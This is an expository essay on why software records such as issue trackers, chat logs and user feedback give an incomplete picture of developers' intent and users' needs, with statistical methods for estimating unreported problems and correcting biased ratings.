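Some gaps have a meaning that only insiders know, so an outsider can't tell whether a blank means agreement or neglect. One developer told interviewers that an issue with no comments "means everything is well". Others leave the description blank because the title is enough for them, or because a related issue contains the details.

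If developers decide things in chat, a later reader could search the chat for what researchers call *rationale*, meaning the reasons for a decision, the options people considered and the arguments on each side. In *Rationale in Development Chat Messages*, Alkadhi, Laţa and colleagues (2017) studied three student teams in Munich that were building mobile apps for companies. Two researchers each spent 13 hours reading all 8,702 messages, and marked every problem under discussion, proposed solution, argument and decision.

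About 9 per cent of the messages contained rationale. Someone in the chat proposed a solution for 79 per cent of the problems. The researchers could find the decision in 48 per cent of those cases, and they could find an argument in favour of only 48 per cent of the decisions. If these percentages can simply be multiplied, the chat contained a decision for about 38 per cent of the problems and a decision with a reason for about 18 per cent. Many of the rest were probably settled face to face, as one student suggested by writing "Probably best if we discuss this in the meeting".

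Alkadhi and colleagues also trained programs to find messages that contained rationale. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged messages that contained rationale, and *recall*, the share of messages with rationale that the programs found. With the natural mix of messages, the best balance of the two was a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.62. For every 100 messages with rationale, the program would find 62 and also flag about 57 without any.

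Precision rose to 0.78 and recall to 0.87 when the researchers removed most of the messages without rationale to make the two groups equal in size. That is an easier test than real chat. With rationale in only 9 per cent of messages, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 0.26, so roughly three in four flagged messages would be irrelevant.

Open-source developers put more of their reasoning in writing. In *How Do Developers Discuss Rationale?*, Alkadhi, Nonnenmacher and colleagues (2018) examined 7,500 messages from the public chat channels of the search library Lucene, the email program Thunderbird and the operating system Ubuntu. A quarter of the messages contained rationale. Their programs detected it with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.79, but did much worse at distinguishing decisions from arguments and proposals, where precision averaged 0.45 and recall 0.43. This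 second task is more important for reconstructing intent, because a proposal that the team rejected is evidence of what it did not want.

Nicknames can also hide who is speaking, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a remark came from someone with authority to decide. A Lucene developer complained in the channel, "I don't know who's who half the time".

*A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs* (2024) describes a method for extracting solutions, and the arguments for and against them, from the titles, descriptions and comments of Jira issues. The method treats the solutions and arguments as unordered sets, which simplifies extraction but discards the order a reader would need to tell which of two conflicting conclusions came last.

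Asking developers to write down their reasons only partly fills the gaps in the record. Alsafwan (2023) divided the rationale for a code change into 15 components and surveyed developers about searching for them. Some components they needed were hard to find, and some developers gave up looking. Alsafwan also studied the forms that projects provide for describing a proposed change, and predicted with high accuracy which headings people would leave empty.

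### How a record goes out of date

Even a complete and accurate entry describes the situation at the time it was written. Suppose the oldest of the forty calendar complaints dates from a version that moved meetings without telling anyone, and later versions send a notice. The person who complained may have minded the surprise more than the move, in which case the complaint concerns a fault that no longer exists.

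A decision can also change without anyone recording the change. If the developers wrote "keep local time" in a chat on Monday and dropped the idea in a meeting on Thursday, the chat message is still the latest written statement on the subject. A reader who follows the sensible rule of trusting the latest document will get the wrong answer.

A decision may also stand after the reasons for it no longer apply. When all the calendar's users worked in one London office, everyone shared the organiser's local time, so a three-word remark was enough. Once the company sold the calendar to firms with staff in New York, the remark no longer settled whose local time to use. The record would contain no reversal, because nobody had made one.

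Li and Zhong, in *An Empirical Study on Obsolete Issue Reports*, measured one kind of ageing in 46,257 reports from five Apache projects. For each report, they found the lines of code that developers had added in response and checked how many were still there:

obsolete ratio = 1 − (added lines that survive ÷ all added lines).

The median ratio was around 0.5 in the three projects with longer histories, Cassandra, HBase and Hive, and around 0.3 in Calcite and Derby. The measure somewhat overstates the loss because it counts a report with no linked change as entirely obsolete. Older reports tended to have higher ratios, but up-to-date and obsolete reports were mixed, so a reader can't discard everything before a certain date.

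Whether code survives is also a loose guide to whether a requirement still holds. Developers can rewrite every line of a feature and keep its behaviour, or reverse the behaviour by changing one line. In one of Li and Zhong's examples, a comment in Hive's code warns programmers against a certain optimisation and cites an old issue report, but most of the code written in response to that report is gone. The warning might still be right, but whoever maintains the file has to work that out without the code that prompted it.

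Open reports also go out of date. Eight of the practitioners who spoke to Montgomery and colleagues described "zombie issues", which stay open although no one is working on them. One said he was reluctant to close issues even though they were neither urgent nor important. An open report is therefore weak evidence that anyone still wants the change. The researchers note that a requirement may no longer fit the system after years or even months, and they advise companies to archive very old issues. Archiving helps the people who use the tracker every day, but it makes the history harder to find for anyone trying to reconstruct why the software works as it does.

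### Projects that run in writing

Aranda and Venolia expected their clearest finding, the difference between the stored history and the true one, to hold outside Microsoft. But they thought the problem might be smaller in some projects, particularly open-source ones, where people communicate almost everything electronically and keep it. They asked other researchers to repeat the study to find out.

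The Linux dispute over restartable sequences supports the exception. The developers argued by email, so anyone can read why Gleixner wanted to declare that there was no regression and why Torvalds refused. In the chat studies, 25 per cent of open-source messages contained rationale, compared with 9 per cent of the students' messages. This also supports the exception, although the students could also meet in person and the projects differed in many other ways.

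Written records can still lack links between bug reports and code. All the projects that Bird and colleagues examined were open source, and in the worst of them 92 per cent of fixed bugs had no recorded link to the code. Lucene's website asks developers to copy official decisions from chat into the issue tracker, but this depends on someone remembering to do it. Working in writing seems to preserve more of the reasons for decisions, but somebody still has to link each reason to the complaint and the code it concerns.

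### What a language model could recover

In the Microsoft study, people had to connect scattered documents because no program of the time could. Aranda and Venolia give the example of a note that a fix won't address another group's concerns about performance, which will go into a separate bug. A person could infer that the two groups had talked, look up the second group's members, find the emails and track down the other bug without knowing its number. Language models can now read thousands of reports in this way.

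A model that did as well as the human readers would have found 519 of the 617 events. Without the customer's bug, it would have found 370 of 397, so for most of these bugs the interviews added very little to the list of what had happened. Careful reading also produced mistakes. In the case with the wrong Won't Fix label, the documents suggested that 15 people had been involved, but interviews reduced the number to nine. Finding out how closely a current model would match the participants' accounts would require repeating the Microsoft study with a model as the reader.

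More skilful reading can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down. The two researchers in Munich read every message and still found no supporting argument for half of the decisions. A model could suggest a reason for each one and might often be right, but nobody could tell from the messages which suggestions were right. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine it. The reason for closing the beta tester's report was not identifiable from the documents on file.

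If an organisation transcribes its meetings, a model can search arguments that people used to make only aloud. A transcript would have helped with the beta tester's report if someone at the meeting had stated the reason, but people with a minute for each bug may well take the reason for granted and leave it unsaid.

A model can also interview the people involved. Aranda and Venolia warn that interviews work only before the participants forget, and they chose bugs that had been closed for a few weeks at most. The calendar's developers left the company long ago. Its coding agent can find the words "keep local time" by reading carefully, but only the person who typed them can now explain what they meant, if the company can find that person and they still remember.

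## Who complains and who stays silent

A customer who dislikes a product can stop using it or complain about it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses *exit* and *voice* in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice leaves a written record of the complaint. A company may see exit in its cancelled subscriptions, but a cancellation rarely comes with a reason. Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality, and would complain most forcefully if they stayed, are often the first to leave when they have an alternative.

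Many dissatisfied people neither complain nor leave. An employee in London whose company chose the shared calendar can't switch to another one on his own, and he may find it easier to put the correct time on a sticky note than to argue with a support desk. The third premise is that the people who spoke up represent the rest, or that researchers can correct for the difference. Testing it requires finding out how people who write complaints differ from those who leave and those who put up with the problem.

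### Three filters

A problem can affect somebody and still never influence the developers. The person may not notice it, may not bother to report it, or may report it and get no hearing. The chance that a problem gets through all three filters is

P(notices) × P(reports | notices) × P(gets a hearing | reports).

The *reporting rate* is how often people report a problem that exists. It depends on whether they notice the problem and whether they then report it, but not on whether developers listen. Modest differences between groups at these three stages multiply. Suppose people in one group are twice as likely as people in another to notice a fault, twice as likely to report it once they notice, and twice as likely to have developers listen once they report it. If the groups are the same size and the fault affects everyone, developers will listen to eight times as many complaints from the first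 group.

Questionnaires can't easily measure how often people notice software faults. Surveys about feedback ask people to recall times when software disappointed them, so they leave out faults the respondents never noticed. Researchers would have to watch people use software with a known fault and check whether they blamed the software, since someone who misses a meeting because the calendar moved it may conclude that she wrote down the wrong time.

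People also blame software for problems caused by their own setup. Ko and Chilana read 300 Mozilla reports that the project had closed as incomplete, invalid or impossible to reproduce. About two thirds described problems caused by the reporter's unusual configuration. One reporter deleted his browser preferences and found that everything worked again.

### Who bothers to report

Reporting a problem takes effort. In Mozilla's *Bug 284807*, a user complained about how hard it was to report a bug. To file one, the user had visited three websites, created two accounts and searched for the bug in three places, which took about half an hour. The user was willing to bet that most people would have given up much earlier.

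In *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and colleagues surveyed software users about their feedback habits twice, in December 2019 (1,040 respondents) and November 2020 (936 respondents). In the first survey, 31 per cent said they had written feedback about software in an app store, on a product forum or on social media. Of those, 78 per cent had used only one of the three channels, so a company that reads only its app reviews will miss many people who write elsewhere. More respondents, 52 per cent, had given an app a star rating, but two thirds of them had done so only when the app prompted them, and developers can't learn what a user wanted from a star rating alone.

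The table gives the percentage of people in each group who said they had written feedback in each channel.

| Group | Respondents | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,040 | 18.2 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Men | 571 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 8.2 |
| Women | 454 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Under 18 | 61 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 50 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| Had worked in software | 171 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
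| Had not worked in software | 869 | 16.3 | 12.2 | 6.0 |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant for app stores and forums but not for social media. The high rates for people aged 35 to 44 are less certain because the group is small, and 34 per cent of it is only 17 people. About 24 per cent of people who spent more than eight hours a day at a computer had posted on a forum, compared with 9 per cent of those who spent one to four hours.

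The second survey asked people why they had stayed silent when software disappointed them. For app stores, 78 per cent agreed with each of three reasons: they would look for an existing answer online, they would look for another app, and they thought a resolution would take too long. Looking for another app is what Hirschman called exit, though people who agreed with the statement had not necessarily left. Looking for an existing answer can also distort the record, because once somebody posts a workaround, later users can find it and have no need to write. Complaints may then stop while the fault remains.

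Forty-eight per cent of respondents said they had not realised that an app review could lead to improvements. More women than men said this (55 per cent compared with 41 per cent), and women were also somewhat more likely to find app stores confusing. Another 51 people wrote in their own words that a review was too much effort. Some of the difference between groups may therefore come from the design of the feedback channels, which companies can change.

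These percentages may not hold for software users in general. Tizard and colleagues used *convenience samples*, meaning they recruited people who were easy to reach. Most came from a pool of volunteers at a German university, from social media or, in the second survey, from student forums at a Chinese university, and all had the chance to win a prize. Students made up 62 per cent of the first sample and 80 per cent of the second, which included only one person over 55. The researchers tried to reduce the bias by recruiting many people through several channels. The variety of channels may have helped, but recruiting more students does not make a sample more representative of other users. People willing to fill in a questionnaire about feedback may also be more likely than most to give feedback.

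The 31 per cent figure counts everyone who had ever written about any software, so it isn't a reporting rate either. Someone who once reviewed a game but didn't report a hundred faults still counts as a person who gives feedback.

### Differences between countries and channels

App reviews let researchers count what people wrote instead of relying on what they remember writing, but app stores provide little information about the reviewers. In *Gender and user feedback*, Guzman and Paredes Rojas (2019) inferred gender from the usernames on 919 reviews from eight countries. According to a summary by Tizard and colleagues, men wrote 57 per cent of the reviews overall and 83 per cent of those from India, while women wrote 67 per cent of those from Australia. These figures are rough, since the average was about 115 reviews per country, but they suggest that women's share of reviews varies by country.

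Reviews by men and women were similar in sentiment, content, rating and length. Guzman and Paredes Rojas took this as a hint that programs relying only on such features would not be biased by gender. That may be true for people who wrote reviews, but the women who stayed silent might have had different complaints from the women who wrote them.

Noei and Lyons, in *A Study of Gender in User Reviews on the Google Play Store*, examined 438,707 reviews of 156 popular apps in Canada and found about twice as many by men as by women. They excluded roughly 40 per cent of the reviews they had collected because their tools could not determine a gender from the reviewer's name. Women wrote more reviews than men for 39 of the apps, including The Wonder Weeks, an app for parents of babies, so the gap depends partly on who uses an app. Calculating reporting rates would require knowing how many men and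 women use each app. The subjects of the reviews also differed somewhat, with devices and connections coming up in 26 per cent of men's reviews and 20 per cent of women's.

Who complains also depends on the channel. Fischer, Tabbassum and Guzmán (2024), in *Do User Backgrounds Matter?*, analysed 2,911 tweets and app reviews and found that, in tweets, women submitted more bug reports than men. A company that read only its app reviews might conclude that women had fewer problems to report.

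Some people describe their problems in places where developers are unlikely to look. In *Along the Margins*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2023) collected posts from 586 Reddit forums for groups such as disabled people, homeless people, ethnic minorities and people in poorer countries. They labelled 2,201 posts that mentioned a large social platform, and 580 of these raised an ethical concern. Some women reported getting LinkedIn messages that began "Hello Mr." Several people complained that fashion searches on Pinterest showed only white women even when they had asked for others. Both complaints were about who the platform treated as its normal user, rather than about software crashing.

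This study's totals should be read with caution. Of the 135 complaints about censorship, 106 concerned one moderator of one forum. The researchers also chose to assume that the user was right and the platform responsible, which raises the count. They did not check whether these users had also complained to the companies, so the study identifies another place to look for complaints but can't show how many the official channels miss.

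### Who gets a hearing at Mozilla

Ko and Chilana's study of Mozilla, which deals mainly with what happens after people report a problem, covers 15 years and 496,766 reports, leaving out only private security fixes. The reports contain contributions from 152,877 email addresses, 64 per cent of which appeared on only one report. About 80 per cent of the addresses belonged to ordinary reporters, who filed 54 per cent of all reports but were never assigned any to fix. Another 18 per cent belonged to people who only commented. The remaining addresses, about 2 per cent, belonged to the project's developers, who therefore filed nearly half of the reports. Anyone using this record to learn what Firefox's users thought will be reading a lot of what its developers told one another.

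About 8,000 people, 6 per cent of ordinary reporters, filed half of the group's reports that led directly to a fix. The overall rate of 13 per cent understates how responsive Mozilla was, because it counts only the first usable report of each problem. Developers closed another 42 per cent of ordinary reports as duplicates, and 73 per cent of those duplicates pointed to a problem that Mozilla fixed. With these included, about 44 per cent of ordinary reports described a problem that the project eventually solved. Two thirds of the duplicates of fixed reports arrived after somebody had attached a patch, so they had little chance of affecting the result.

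Ko and Chilana concluded that reporting bugs is a skill. The 8,000 successful reporters had learned to write good reports over several years and were most active before a release, much like the beta testers of commercial software. *BugsRepo* (2025), a collection of Mozilla bug reports for researchers, sets out what a good report should contain: what the software did, what it should have done, the steps that reproduce the fault, and details such as the software version. Developers often can't reproduce a problem when these are missing. The statement of what the software should have done is especially useful for reconstructing intent, but unskilled reporters may leave it out.

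Some users object to needing this skill. One commenter, a nursing student, had spent a long time isolating the messages that caused an error and was furious when the report made no progress. The student asked the developers, "Do you do your own x-rays before going to the doctor?"

Skill is a plausible explanation for the concentration of fixes, but not the only one. The 8,000 are by definition the people with the most fixed reports, and someone who files fifty reports has more chances of a fix than someone who files one. Filing early could also have helped, because ordinary reports became less likely to lead to a fix over the years.

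The way developers treat users may also influence who stays long enough to become skilled at reporting bugs. *Bug Tracking Systems as Public Spheres* quotes two users with opposite experiences. One got "some snotty reply" from a programmer who told him he was wrong, although the next release fixed the bug. The other saw his reports fixed promptly and was allowed to close other people's. Ko and Chilana suggest that bad early experiences may explain why so few people learn to write good reports.

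### Tone, length and stars

Developers who receive thousands of complaints have to decide which to read first, and common ways of sorting them favour some writers over others. *Does Culture Matter?* (Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman, 2021) followed up a study of 2,560 app reviews, *User feedback in the app store* (Guzman, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018), by comparing 3,120 reviews in five languages from eight countries. It grouped the countries using published scores for national culture, including one for individualism, and found that reviewers in more individualistic countries, such as the United States and Britain, wrote longer reviews and gave lower ratings. A program that treats long reviews as more informative, or low ratings as more urgent, would put complaints from those countries ahead of equally serious ones from China or Pakistan.

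The differences were small. By the study's figures, individualism accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in length and 0.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Each combination of cultural scores also included only two countries, so something other than culture could explain the results. The bias is worth checking for, but nationality is a poor predictor of how many stars an individual reviewer will give.

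Evidence about personality is more limited. For *Exploring the Relationship Between Personality Traits and User Feedback* (2023), Biryuk and Maalej asked 56 students to review five features of their university's teaching software and take a personality test. Students who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and frustration, mentioned more features in their comments and gave one feature lower ratings. The lower rating was the only significant result among 25 comparisons of traits with ratings, about what chance alone would produce. Because the researchers asked every participant for feedback, the study can't show who volunteers it.

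Developers' replies measure more directly whose reviews get attention. Noei and Lyons found that developers answered a greater share of men's reviews than women's. Women gave more stars and wrote more positively, and earlier research had found that developers reply more often to negative reviews, so women may have received fewer replies because their reviews were more positive. Noei and Lyons worry about a loop in which developers respond more to men, the apps come to suit men better, and women write even fewer reviews. Their data cover six months and can't show whether this happens.

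Rudeness does not reliably help either. Imran and Sarker (2025), in *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, studied 81 bug discussions on GitHub that contained insults, swearing or other hostile comments. In 17 of them, users considered a bug critical and maintainers had dismissed it or been slow to act. Only 29 per cent of the hostile issue threads had a link to a proposed code change, compared with 36 and 40 per cent of issues in two other studies. But with 79 such threads, the true figure could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent, and the researchers had no matched group of polite threads from the same projects. The hostility could also be a result of bugs going unfixed rather than a cause.

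### When a few experts can speak for everyone

The evidence so far makes experienced reporters look like a source of bias, but they also do a lot of work for other people. In some of the fixed reports that Ko and Chilana read, the reporter had to diagnose the problem before anyone could write a patch. Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *Information needs in bug reports*, analysed the questions asked in 600 Mozilla and Eclipse reports and found that users did more than report bugs. Someone has to answer those questions, and Mozilla's quality-assurance site describes the chance that an ordinary user will ever reply as "unfortunately low", although it adds that such users report many very real bugs.

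The case for relying on experts is most convincing for crashes. Nearly everyone wants a program not to crash, so developers don't need to know how many people hold that view. They need one good report. If each affected person has the same small chance *r* of reporting a crash, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose a crash affects 5,000 people and each independently has a one in a thousand chance, *r*, of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then over 99 per cent. Whether that person is a young woman or a middle-aged programmer makes no difference to the others affected.

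If the crash affects only 100 people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A crash that happens only on a cheap phone, or only alongside a screen reader, may go unreported if few experts have that setup. Experts represent other users best when a fault harms everyone and is likely to occur on the experts' own machines.

Defaults are different because the right choice depends on what most people need. A *default* is the setting people get unless they change it. An expert who dislikes one can quickly change it, while a beginner may not know that the setting exists. When experts do complain about defaults, they may be asking for something that makes the program harder for everyone else, so even many well-written reports from them can't establish what beginners want. Mozilla's developers were aware of this problem when they turned down requests on the grounds that regular users would not benefit.

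Design assumptions can exclude people in a similar way. Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe give the example of YouTube's first mobile app in *Elicitation Revisited for More Inclusive Requirements Engineering*. About 10 per cent of videos were uploaded upside down because the software did not account for left-handed users. Even a skilled right-handed expert could have tested the app for weeks without seeing the problem.

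The same is true of accessibility. A sighted programmer is unlikely to notice that a button has no label for a screen reader to read aloud. Tizard and colleagues report that requests about vision, hearing, cognitive impairment and other accessibility needs made up only 1.2 per cent of reviews in one sample from Google's app store, so a company that ranks requests by frequency would miss them. An expert who has the disability in question can still help. One blind user who writes clear reports may represent other blind users better than a thousand sighted reviewers.

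People who can't read English have the most reason to complain about a missing translation, but they are also the least able to report it if the tracker is in English. This point and the contrast between crashes and defaults are both inferences from how the filters work, and they still need direct testing. Tizard and colleagues list issue trackers among the channels that researchers have not yet studied in this way.

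Some people want the calendar's time-zone rule and others don't, so it is more like a default setting than a crash. People who are content with a calendar have little reason to open a support ticket. Their silence would be less of a problem in app store reviews, because 65 per cent of the reviewers in Tizard and colleagues' first survey said they had written to show appreciation. On product forums, which are closer to a support desk, the most common motive was to get help. The three messages in favour of the rule could therefore represent many more people than the forty complaints do, or nobody beyond their senders.

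The number of complaints may also partly reflect how strongly people feel. The company could try to correct statistically for people who stayed silent, but it would first need some information about them. Tizard and colleagues advise development teams to seek out underrepresented groups directly, with interviews or questionnaires. For the calendar, the company would ask some of the invitees who never wrote in. It should also ask the interpreter, who isn't on its list of users.

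## Estimating the problems nobody reported

The company that runs the calendar has forty-three messages and thousands of invitees who never wrote. Interviews cost money, so it might first ask whether a calculation could make up for the missing messages. A calculation can sometimes account for faults that nobody reported, as long as several people tend to report the same fault independently. It mostly can't account for opinions that nobody expressed, unless the company knows from another source how likely satisfied and dissatisfied people are to write.

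### Two products with the same ratings

Suppose 10,000 people use a product that has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and 80 per cent are satisfied. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied users press a button, the company receives 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down.

A second product also has 10,000 users, but only 28.6 per cent of them are satisfied, and 2.8 per cent of both satisfied and dissatisfied users press a rating button. This product also receives 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. The share of satisfied users is not identifiable from these ratings, because both products produce the same 280, and more users would only add ratings in the same proportions.

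Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything else on record. The first product's ratings fit this description, because a rating is more likely to be missing if it would have been positive. The second product's ratings don't, and their simple average gives the right answer.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, express the difficulty as algebra. Let *q* be the share of satisfied users, *a* the response rate of satisfied users and *b* the response rate of dissatisfied users. Then

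thumbs up ÷ all users = q × a

thumbs down ÷ all users = (1 − q) × b.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of *q*, *a* and *b* fit the same ratings. Counts of bug reports are similarly ambiguous. If one office files fifty reports and another files ten, the first may have more faults or more people inclined to report them.

### What repeat reports reveal

City governments have the same problem with fallen trees and potholes. New York's 311 service for reporting them receives over 3 million reports a year, but the city can't tell whether a neighbourhood with few reports has few problems or residents who don't report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to separate the two using only the reports. It adapts an idea from ecology, where repeat sightings of the same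 species are evidence of how many species observers have missed.

In their model, a problem appears at a moment nobody records and lasts until someone fixes it. While it lasts, people report it independently of one another at a steady average rate, λ. The first report shows that the problem exists. The analyst starts a clock at that moment, counts any further reports, and stops the clock when the city inspects the problem or starts work on it, or after 100 days. The estimated reporting rate for a type of problem is

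λ = reports after the first ÷ days observed after the first report,

with both totals taken over all the problems of that type. The first report has to stay out of the count because a problem without one would not be in the data at all.

Once λ is known, the average wait for a first report is 1/λ, and the chance that anyone ever reports a problem lasting *T* days is

1 − e^(−λT).

The decision to stop counting reports may depend on those already received, but not on later ones. A city can inspect a tree sooner because many people have called about it, but an analyst who always stopped just before the second report would count zero further reports every time. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated problems with a true rate of two reports a day. Their method gave estimates of about 2.0, while stopping at the last report gave between 8.6 and 9.0. Counting only how many problems people reported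 each day gave between 1.2 and 6.0, depending on how many problems the simulation created, although the reporting rate never changed.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a tracker lists ten problems that affect group A and ten that affect group B. Each problem lasts 60 days.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on the tracker | 10 | 10 |
| Reports after the first | 110 | 3 |
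| Days observed after the first report | 550 | 300 |
| Estimated reports per day for each problem | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Chance that anyone reports a 60-day problem | Over 99.9% | About 45% |
| Estimated number of problems, including unreported ones | 10 | 22 |

According to the estimate, group B has more than twice as many problems as group A, including about twelve that are missing from the tracker. Developers who counted only the distinct problems reported would find the groups equal. Those who counted reports would conclude that B's software worked much better, because B filed 13 reports and A filed 120.

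Three repeat reports are very little evidence, however. A standard 95 per cent interval for B's rate runs from about 0.002 to 0.029 reports a day, which would put the number of problems between 12 and 86. The low rate also doesn't prove that B's members are reluctant to write, since there may be fewer of them to run into each problem.

The result depends heavily on how long problems last. If B's problems stayed in the software for two years instead of 60 days, the same rate would mean that somebody eventually reported nearly all of them.

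Even a precise estimate would give only the number of unreported problems, without describing them or showing what B's members wanted the software to do. Developers can use it to decide where to look.

### Trees, street lights and a storm

Liu and colleagues applied the method to requests about street trees that New Yorkers sent to the city's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They left out problems the department hadn't inspected, because it marks duplicates only for inspected ones. They also removed repeat calls from the same person where they could. This left 81,638 problems.

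People reported more serious problems sooner. The estimated wait for a first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens for a tree reported as a hazard, in poor condition and with the highest risk score. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. When estimated by small neighbourhood and adjusted for the type of problem, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times the rate in Queens. Rates were higher in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer or whiter, or had more graduates.

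In Chicago, the researchers used reports of potholes, broken street lights, open fire hydrants and similar problems. Denser areas again had higher reporting rates, but areas with higher incomes or more graduates had lower ones. If the link between income and reporting reverses between two American cities, differences in reporting between men and women, or between beginners and experts, could also reverse between two software products. An organisation therefore can't safely use a correction measured elsewhere.

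The New York comparison also depends on a modelling choice. Most problems were reported only once, a larger share than the basic model predicts. Liu and colleagues therefore assumed that some problems could never attract a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests, such as having a tree pruned. Their preferred model puts 66 per cent of problems in this class. They also published results without this class and described them as similar. The differences between types of problem are similar, but the twofold gap between Manhattan and Queens almost disappears. The published coefficients then imply a wait of about 12 days for the same hazardous tree in either borough.

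Tropical Storm Isaias allowed a partial check, because the damage happened at a roughly known time. The storm hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues compared the real delays with those their preferred model predicted. When they sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average real and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual problems, the correlation was only 0.20.

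The model could be right despite the low figure for individual problems. When people report at random moments, the wait for any one report varies a great deal, even if the average rate is exactly right. The low figure does mean that the method is suitable for comparing groups of problems but not for estimating how long a particular problem went unnoticed. People may also report differently after a storm, when the city asks them to look for damage.

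### Giving quiet groups their proper weight

Repeat reports help to estimate how many faults are missing from a record. Surveys have a similar problem with missing opinions, and statisticians have two standard ways to correct for it. *Inverse-probability weighting* weights each response by the inverse of its chance of arriving, so a reply that had a one in fifty chance of arriving counts as fifty. *Post-stratification* divides the population into groups, averages the answers in each, and weights each average by the group's share of the population. For example, suppose administrators make up 20 per cent of a product's users but 80 per cent of those who send feedback. If 30 per cent of the administrators who write and 70 per cent of the other users who write want a change, a simple average gives 38 per cent support, but post-stratification gives 62 per cent. Weighting each response by the inverse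 of its group's response rate gives the same result.

Both corrections assume that, within each group, people who want the change are as likely to write as people who don't. If frustrated administrators write more often than satisfied ones, the 30 per cent is wrong, and the correction carries the error into the total. In the two-product example, where all users form a single group, post-stratification would give 28.6 per cent for both products.

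Finer groups help only if they separate people by their reasons for complaining. A company may know each user's country and account type but not who had a bad morning, which may be what prompted the complaint.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down for language models

Morandi and Viswanathan at Cisco studied this difficulty in users' ratings of chatbot answers. Most users don't rate answers, and dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. The researchers wanted to estimate the share of all answers that users would find satisfactory.

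The experiment needed data in which the true share of good answers was known, so it used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and model answers with quality scores from GPT-4. Software grouped the prompts for 20,000 of these answers by topic. About half the answers didn't fit any topic and were dropped, which left 10,232 in 18 topics. An answer counted as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5 per cent did. Because the scores came from an AI model, the experiment tests whether a method can recover a known number from biased ratings, but not whether that number matches what people think.

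The researchers then simulated users who rated only some of the answers. In each topic, satisfied users had a fixed chance of responding, between 2 and 12 per cent. In the main experiment, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. The simulated users always gave their true opinion, so all the bias came from who responded.

The simple average of these ratings was 26 per cent, 36 points too low. Weighting by topic raised the estimate to 38 per cent. This was still 25 points too low because the weighting could correct for topics with few ratings, but not for satisfied users within each topic who left no rating.

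The most successful method was a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a *prior*, and adjusts it to fit the data. The priors covered only how people respond, with about 7 per cent of satisfied users expected to rate an answer and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Both figures had wide margins. The model estimated that 55 per cent of answers were good, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 to 72 per cent.

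Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the experiment with other levels of bias, from none to dissatisfied users being thirty times as likely to respond. The model with these priors missed the true figure by between 4 and 13 points. In the main experiment it missed by 8 points, while four Bayesian models without these priors missed by 22 to 33. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, simple weighting by topic was almost exact, and the model with the priors missed by about 12 points because it still corrected for bias.

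The test also favoured the priors, because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from between 2 and 12 per cent, and the average of that range, 7 per cent, is also the centre of the prior. A real company would not know this figure so well.

For companies without such knowledge, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating the priors from the ratings, assuming that about half of users are satisfied. The response rate of satisfied users is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up gives how much more often dissatisfied users respond. In the example with two products, satisfied users have a response rate of 1.6 per cent and dissatisfied users 2.5 times that rate. These rates fit the ratings exactly if 50 per cent of users are satisfied, so the method returns its own assumption whether the true share is 80 per cent or 28.6 per cent.

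Morandi and Viswanathan deny that the procedure is circular. They argue that the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess, and that a company should set them once and keep them when it updates the product. The method could then detect whether satisfaction had gone up or down, as long as people's rating habits stayed the same. But wide priors give wide intervals, and the company would still need outside evidence to know the level of satisfaction. If a company has a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged separately, the researchers recommend checking the estimate against it.

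### Why bug trackers are harder than potholes

Liu and colleagues suggest that their method could also work for bug reports on sites such as GitHub. The method requires people to report the same problem independently and somebody to record which reports are duplicates, but bug trackers often meet neither condition.

Projects discourage duplicate reports. The checklist in Mozilla's *Bug Writing Guidelines* asks people to check that nobody has already reported the bug, and an older Mozilla page tells users who find an existing report "do not report it again", though they may add a useful comment. People who search first still report new problems but don't repeat reports they find, so repeat reports arrive more slowly than first reports would, and the method overestimates how many problems are hidden. In the worked example, if searching had prevented half of group B's repeat reports, the true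 rate would be 0.02 a day and ten known problems would imply about 14 in total, not 22.

The discouragement may also affect some groups more than others. According to Bugzilla's *Make frequently reported bugs more obvious for enter bug form*, a request to improve Mozilla's reporting form, new users had to use a form with a built-in duplicate search, while more experienced users saw a standard form with a written reminder. If the search worked, new users would file fewer duplicates than experienced users who were equally willing to report, and the method would overestimate how many of new users' problems went unreported.

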